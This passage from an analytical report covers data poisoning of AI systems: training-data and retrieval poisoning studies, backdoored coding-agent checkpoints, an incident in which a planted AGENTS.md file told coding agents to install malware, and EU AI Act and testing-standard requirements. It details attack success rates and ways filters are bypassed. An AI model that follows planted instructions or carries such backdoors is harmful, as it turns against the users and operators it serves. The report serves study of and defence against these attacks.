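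Web text in general is harder to protect. An archive such as Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare with, and an ordinary web page may change completely for legitimate reasons. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many sites, so that an attacker would have to tamper with many sites.

### Incidents and campaigns

The best-known incident involved Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist abuse. It is unclear how much Tay learned from these users, because some of the posts came from a feature that repeated whatever a user told it to. Microsoft didn't publish enough about the system to distinguish the repeated posts from any that Tay had learned to produce.

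The Pravda network consists of websites that republish pro-Russian news in many languages on a huge scale. Few people read them, which led some researchers to suspect that the intended audience was language models. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers to questions about those claims. Later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots and found such claims in only 5% of the answers, mostly on subjects that reputable sources hadn't covered. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference.

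Neither result shows that the network changed a model through its training data. Several chatbots in NewsGuard's test linked to the network's articles, which suggests that the chatbots found them by searching the web at run time. A tester could separate the two routes by asking the same questions with web search switched off, and by comparing models whose training data ended before and after the network began publishing.

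*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that people who object to AI have tried to spoil training data. It tracked the output of three tools that website owners can use against AI companies' crawlers. Two are "tarpits", which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste its time. The third, Poison Fountain, serves normal-looking text and code with deliberate errors. Common Crawl had stored 564 different documents from three sites running such tools. One page from a tarpit called Nepenthes had also reached FineWeb, a filtered dataset that developers use for pretraining.

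The filters that developers use are a weak defence against such material. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found fabricated facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the code samples from Poison Fountain. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public set of filters for code, compared with 95.0% of genuine code. Only 16.4% of the tarpit output passed the filters for text, but a small change in punctuation raised this to 91.9%. The filters evidently test a document's form and not its correctness.

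The 564 documents aren't comparable to the 250 that planted a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Those 250 all trained the model to give the same response to the same trigger, whereas assorted errors and nonsense don't reinforce any single behaviour. The 564 documents are evidence that people have tried to spoil training data and that some of their output got in, but not that it affected any model.

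Graf and colleagues provide some evidence about how planted text might affect a model. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included short comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Airbus over Boeing. The comments made up 0.001% to 0.1% of the training text. The models assigned a higher probability to statements that favoured the chosen company, but clean instruction training removed much of this effect. The smallest model kept about 40% of it and the two largest kept less than 15%. These figures measure probabilities, not what the models wrote.

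Graf and colleagues also examined the effect of rewriting web text with a language model before training. Rewriting removed the signal from attacks that rely on gibberish or repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the planted false claims survived. A defence that works against strange-looking text may therefore do much less against false claims in ordinary-looking text.

### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints for coding agents

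*Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), warns about tampering in post-training, where poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) can make coding agents run malicious code on a user's computer. The warning is not in itself evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack.

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) is a laboratory demonstration that shares three authors with the post. It fine-tuned two open models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to issue a harmful command when a trigger appears in something the agent reads, such as a file. It then tested the finished agents on tasks like those in the training data and on five well-known public software projects that weren't in it.

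On unfamiliar projects, the attack never succeeded when the number of tampered examples was 10% or less of the number of clean ones. Depending on the model and the command, it succeeded 33% to 63% of the time at 25%, and 84% to 95% of the time at 50%. On familiar tasks, it succeeded at least 86% of the time at 25%. A test that used only tasks resembling the training data would therefore have greatly overstated how well the attack works at 25%.

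Syros and colleagues added a matching clean example for every tampered one, so at the 50% level the tampered examples made up a quarter of the training set. An outsider who contributes a few records to a public dataset would struggle to reach that share. The attacker in this study controls all of the fine-tuning and publishes the resulting model, so the experiment is better evidence about malicious checkpoints than about poisoned datasets.

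Someone who downloads such a checkpoint may see little wrong with it. Fine-tuning on the tampered data lowered the models' scores on ordinary programming tasks, but a short period of further training on such tasks recovered much of the loss. The backdoor remained, and in the smaller model its success rate was 94.8% before this training and 96.2% after it. After the further training, that model also scored higher than the original on one benchmark, 35.6% against 31.0%, though the original hadn't received the extra training. A user comparing the two scores might well choose the tampered model.

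### Sources that a model reads at run time

Outsiders can more directly influence systems that fetch documents while answering a question. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that between 17% and 23% of the pages retrieved by three programs that write research reports were pages that the public can contribute to. The study scores an attack in stages, by whether the program retrieves an altered page and whether the finished report then mentions what the attacker inserted. Reporting the stages separately shows whether a defence kept the tampered text from being retrieved or kept the model from using it.

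The broadest test of tampered collections is by Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They tried 13 attacks and 7 defences on collections of documents for answering questions. For each attack there were 100 target questions, chosen so that the system didn't give the attacker's answer when nobody had tampered with the collection. The system fetched the five texts most similar to the question and passed them to a language model, GPT-4o-mini. These are the success rates of four attacks on one collection, Natural Questions:

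| Attack | Original collection | Medium expansion | Large expansion | Original, with TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (false answer) | 62% | 11% | 3% | 5% |
| Prompt injection (false answer) | 94% | 16% | 8% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AK (false answer) | 88% | 50% | 20% | 4% |
| JamInject (refusal to answer) | 85% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

The drop occurred because the expansions added texts that contain the correct answers to questions. In the original collection, a search usually found one such text, which left four of the five places for tampered ones. In the expanded versions, correct texts filled more of the places. A million extra documents about other subjects would not have had this effect, so the result doesn't show that large collections are safer than small ones. It fits the pattern in training data, where clean records tend to weaken an attack only if they relate to the same behaviour.

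An operator can therefore get some protection by collecting several independent sources on each important question. This is hardest for obscure subjects and recent events, which may have only one good source. It also works less well against some attacks, such as CorruptRAG-AK, which still succeeded 44% of the time on another collection, MS-MARCO, after the large expansion.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues conclude that current defences fail to give robust protection, which is true of most of those they tested. Two filters that look for statistically unusual texts changed attack success rates on Natural Questions by at most four percentage points. Instructions that make the model reason about the texts it receives worked well against attacks that cause refusals, but much less well against those that cause false answers. TrustRAG, which combines filtering with changes to how the model uses the texts,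 did far better. None of the 13 attacks succeeded against it more than 6% of the time on Natural Questions.

However, with TrustRAG the system answered only 68% to 72% of questions correctly under the attacks that plant a false answer, so most of its errors were not the ones the attacker wanted. The defence itself may have caused some of these errors. The Phantom attack had no effect even on the undefended system, which answered 99% of those questions correctly, but with TrustRAG the figure fell to 82%. The attacks were also fixed ones from earlier papers, so the 6% doesn't measure how well TrustRAG would resist an attacker who had studied it.

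The same benchmark includes agents with a memory, which store earlier tasks with their solutions and look up similar ones when a new task arrives. An attacker who can write to the memory can plant a bad solution for the agent to copy. Zhang, Xin and colleagues report high success rates for AgentPoison, an attack designed for such agents, and for attacks they adapted from those used on ordinary document collections. Because the agents look up old tasks by their similarity to the new one, an attacker can use much the same method against a memory as against a document collection.

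An incident from October 2026 shows that attackers have begun to try something similar outside the laboratory. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the company Forever Security found a planted instruction file in a customer's downloads folder. Coding agents read such files for guidance on how to work, and this one contained an instruction to install known malware. The company says it stopped the agent before any code ran. It also says that similar files took control of two widely used agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, in its own tests. The company couldn't find out how the file had got there, so nobody knows how many other computers received one.

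## What laws, standards and developers' reports require

The European Union's AI Act requires the providers of some AI systems to protect them against data poisoning, but leaves the methods for testing that protection to technical standards, which are late. Testers can meanwhile use voluntary guidance from NIST, the software-security foundation OWASP and the research organisation MITRE. A 2026 proposal would have the US government organise attacks on leading developers.

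### The duty in the AI Act

Article 15 of the Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of "high-risk" systems. Its fifth paragraph, as given in the European Commission's *Article 15*, calls for measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)". The same sentence covers model poisoning, which in the Act refers to tampering with the pre-trained components that a developer builds on. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model therefore has to consider backdoors in that model as well as tampering with its own data.

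The EU AI Act has two main groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as assessing people's credit or sorting job applications. Annex I covers AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws regulate. A model that decides on personal loans would fall under Annex III, but an office spam filter would almost certainly fall outside both groups.

The duty doesn't apply yet. It would have covered most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amendment postponed it days before it was due to start (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It will now apply to standalone systems from 2 December 2027 and to those embedded in products from 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). Machinery now follows a separate route, under which the Commission may add requirements for AI through the EU's machinery law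 (SCL, *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*).

Even when the duty applies, it will be hard to tell from Article 15 alone whether a system complies. The article requires only solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and doesn't specify how much tampering a system must withstand, how to test it or what result counts as a pass. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but a backdoor can leave accuracy unchanged, so buyers can't rely on that figure to reveal one. The fifth paragraph also refers to "unauthorised third parties", which fits an outsider better than an employee with permission to edit the training data.

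Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55. Article 55, which covers the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks, requires adversarial testing and adequate cybersecurity but doesn't mention data poisoning by name.

### The draft standard

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing a standard for the cybersecurity paragraph at the Commission's request. Providers don't have to follow it, but once the EU has listed it in its Official Journal, those who do will be presumed to have met the duty. Most providers will probably treat its tests as the ones they need to pass.

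The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026. The German consultation ran until 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A formal vote would normally follow, but the organisations may skip it if the consultation goes well, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If they did, they would deal with the comments in the next version, so a valid criticism of the poisoning tests might change the text only after providers had started to rely on it.

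The draft defines data poisoning more broadly than the Act does, because it includes tampering with data that a system retrieves at run time. It also states that it will provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is good enough. But its clause on testing resistance to poisoning is less than a page long and lacks the separate headings that the clause on adversarial testing has for test design and for assumptions about what the attacker knows. A clause of that length could require a stated attack budget, a clean control and an adaptive attack, but it would have little room to explain how to choose them.

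If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the draft lets the provider use another measure and justify the choice in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible, given how many defences have failed in experiments. It also means the authorities will need enough expertise to notice when a provider has replaced a difficult test with an easy one.

AESIA's *Cybersecurity guideline* (2025), Spain's interim and non-binding advice, recommends that companies list a system's assets and vulnerabilities, choose controls for them and regularly review whether the controls work. It uses "model poisoning" to mean direct changes to a model, usually during an update or in federated learning, whereas the Act uses the term for tampered pre-trained components. A company that says it has tested for model poisoning should therefore say which it means.

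### Guidance for testers

NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, describes attacks, defences and the defences' known limits, but it isn't a test procedure. NIST also offers Dioptra, free software for running attacks and defences on a model and recording the settings so that others can repeat the experiment. The user still has to choose the attacks, the budget and the controls. MITRE's ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems, including poisoning training data. A tester can use it as a checklist of these techniques, but it doesn't provide a way to measure how well a defence blocks them.

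OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* contains 32 tests, including one for poisoned training sets and another for poisoned fine-tuning. Version 1.0 appeared in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, an introduction published by a security company. OWASP lists the guide as an "incubator" project, its label for early-stage work.

Srivastava suggests checking whether malicious or wrongly labelled data can influence a model's behaviour. Such data can influence any system that learns from data, so a tester finds out more by measuring how many records it takes and how large the effect is. Srivastava also suggests a more useful test for retrieval, in which the tester adds a document with malicious instructions to the collection and checks whether the system treats those instructions as trustworthy.

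### One procedure, step by step

OWASP's *LLM03*, an entry in an older list of risks for language models, recommends measuring the loss during training, among other steps, to detect poisoning. The loss is higher the worse the model predicts its training text. The average loss is too coarse to reveal a small attack. In the training text of Souly and colleagues' largest model, tampered documents with five times the average loss of clean text would have raised the overall average by only about 0.0006%. Measuring each record's loss separately would be more sensitive, but Koh and colleagues' attacks got past a filter that did this.

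Another step is to run the trained model on specific test inputs and look for signs of an attack. This can work if the inputs contain the trigger or concern the subject of a planted preference, but otherwise it can easily miss a backdoor. Without the trigger, Hu and colleagues' tampered agents would issue the planted command less than once per 1,000 ordinary requests on average.

OWASP also recommends an alert when the number of skewed responses exceeds a threshold. If an untampered model gives skewed answers 1% of the time and the tester checks 1,000 answers, an alert at 17 skewed answers would go off by mistake about 3% of the time. If tampering raised the rate to 2%, the alert would go off nearly 80% of the time. The tester needs a clean control to measure the normal rate and choose the threshold. The alert should also depend on the rate of skewed answers rather than their number, which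 will rise if more people use the system.

Human reviewers then examine the responses. They may notice things a program misses, such as the fragments of planted text in models that the Microsoft scanner cleared. But people also miss a lot, as the annotators did in the experiment that *SAGE* cites. Mixing known tampered cases into the material would show how often the reviewers catch them.

These steps can find an attack, but if they find nothing, the tester can't tell whether the data is clean or the search was too weak. OWASP's suggestion of deliberately poisoning the training data, for example to make a model promote a brand or refuse requests, comes closer to a sound test. The tester would still have to set a tampering budget and train control models on clean data. Testing two attacks with and without the defence, using three random seeds, takes 18 training runs, because both attacks can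 share the clean models. That is feasible for fine-tuning but not for pretraining a large model. Because both attacks are fixed, someone who knows the defence should also try to adapt them to it.

OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends reproducible training, records of who has handled the data, and adversarial testing before release. Reproducible training would also let testers compare tampered models more exactly with models trained on clean data.

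### What a developer's report would need to include

Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't require providers to publish the results of poisoning tests, and the technical documentation the Act requires is for the authorities, not the public. Outsiders therefore depend largely on what developers choose to disclose, for instance in system cards and risk reports that describe the testing of new models.

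A developer's statement that it searched for tampering and found none would be of little use by itself. Readers would also need to know which training data the search covered, how often the same search caught attacks planted as a test, and how often it raised false alarms on clean data or models. They would need to know how many attacks were planted and how much tampering each was allowed. A developer could publish these figures without explaining how its filters work.

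### A proposal for official exercises

In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) propose that the US government fund regular test attacks on leading AI companies. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into the systems that hold the training data and models. Private security firms would be given some access at the start and try to poison a model. Banerjee and Aarne separate the two tasks because few teams are expert in both.

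The programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in its second year. In the third year, taking part could become compulsory for leading developers with large federal contracts. The attackers would have full access and know the defences in the early rounds, then lose these advantages step by step, which would show how much security is needed to stop them. Forethought's proposed contest would instead give the attackers more help whenever they fail.

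Banerjee and Aarne cite as a precedent Eligible Receiver 97, a classified US exercise held in 1997. Using only publicly available tools, a National Security Agency team exposed serious weaknesses in military networks and critical infrastructure, and the findings led to the creation of what became US Cyber Command. The case is good evidence that an exercise can reveal weaknesses and prompt reform, but it doesn't show that a system that passes one is secure.

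They also say that poisoning is already happening. As an example, they report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek used those repositories to train its R1 model, and that this let users bypass the model's safeguards. Outsiders would find this hard to confirm, because people can also bypass the safeguards of untampered models. Comparing R1 with a version trained without the planted text would show whether the text was responsible.

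The proposal also asks NIST to write voluntary security standards with three levels, defined by the adversary they should withstand:

| Level | Adversary | People | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminal groups, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees | About 10 | Up to $1 million |
| 2 | Many foreign intelligence agencies | About 100 | Up to $10 million |
| 3 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 | Nearly $1 billion |

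Levels based on an attacker's money and staff make sense for break-ins, but they are a poor guide to poisoning through public data, which an attacker can do very cheaply, for example by buying expired domains. For poisoning tests, each level would also need a tampering budget for each data source.

Banerjee and Aarne's own example shows why the budget matters. In it, a filter catches 99.9% of tampered documents, and a model is trained on 100 trillion tokens. If 250 documents were still enough for a backdoor in a model that large, which nobody has tested, an adversary would have to plant 250,000 to get 250 past the filter. They stress that this is only 0.00029% of the text. But at the rate Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, it would mean trying about 190 million pages, so the filter would be a serious obstacle to an adversary who relied on comments.

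One objection to the exercises is that poisoning a real training run could ruin it. Banerjee and Aarne would therefore have the attackers use separate test systems, though they aren't confident that these would be realistic enough. They also don't know how to test attacks on pretraining, because later training might remove the planted behaviour. Smaller experiments can answer part of this question. Hu and colleagues, for example, took models with up to 4 billion parameters through every stage of training. A developer could also plant known tampered documents in a copy of its real corpus and count how many its filters catch, and Banerjee and Aarne recommend something similar as a routine check. If a filter caught all of 300 planted documents, it would probably miss fewer than 1% of others of the same kind.

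Secrecy is harder to resolve. The government would classify the results to keep adversaries from using them as a guide, and would share anonymised lessons with the participating companies. Customers and independent researchers couldn't then check whether the exercise had a clean control or a realistic budget. TrojAI published its scores, but its models were made for the competition, whereas these exercises could expose weaknesses in systems that companies rely on. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the number of attacks, their budgets and how many succeeded, but keep the techniques secret.

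The results could also give false assurance. If ten independent attacks on a company all failed, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 26%, and a small pilot might not include even ten. The attackers might be less skilled or less patient than a foreign intelligence agency. The proposal would eventually require companies to take part but not to pass, which reduces the pressure to make the exercises easy. A company could still advertise that it had taken part, and its customers could not tell how it had done.
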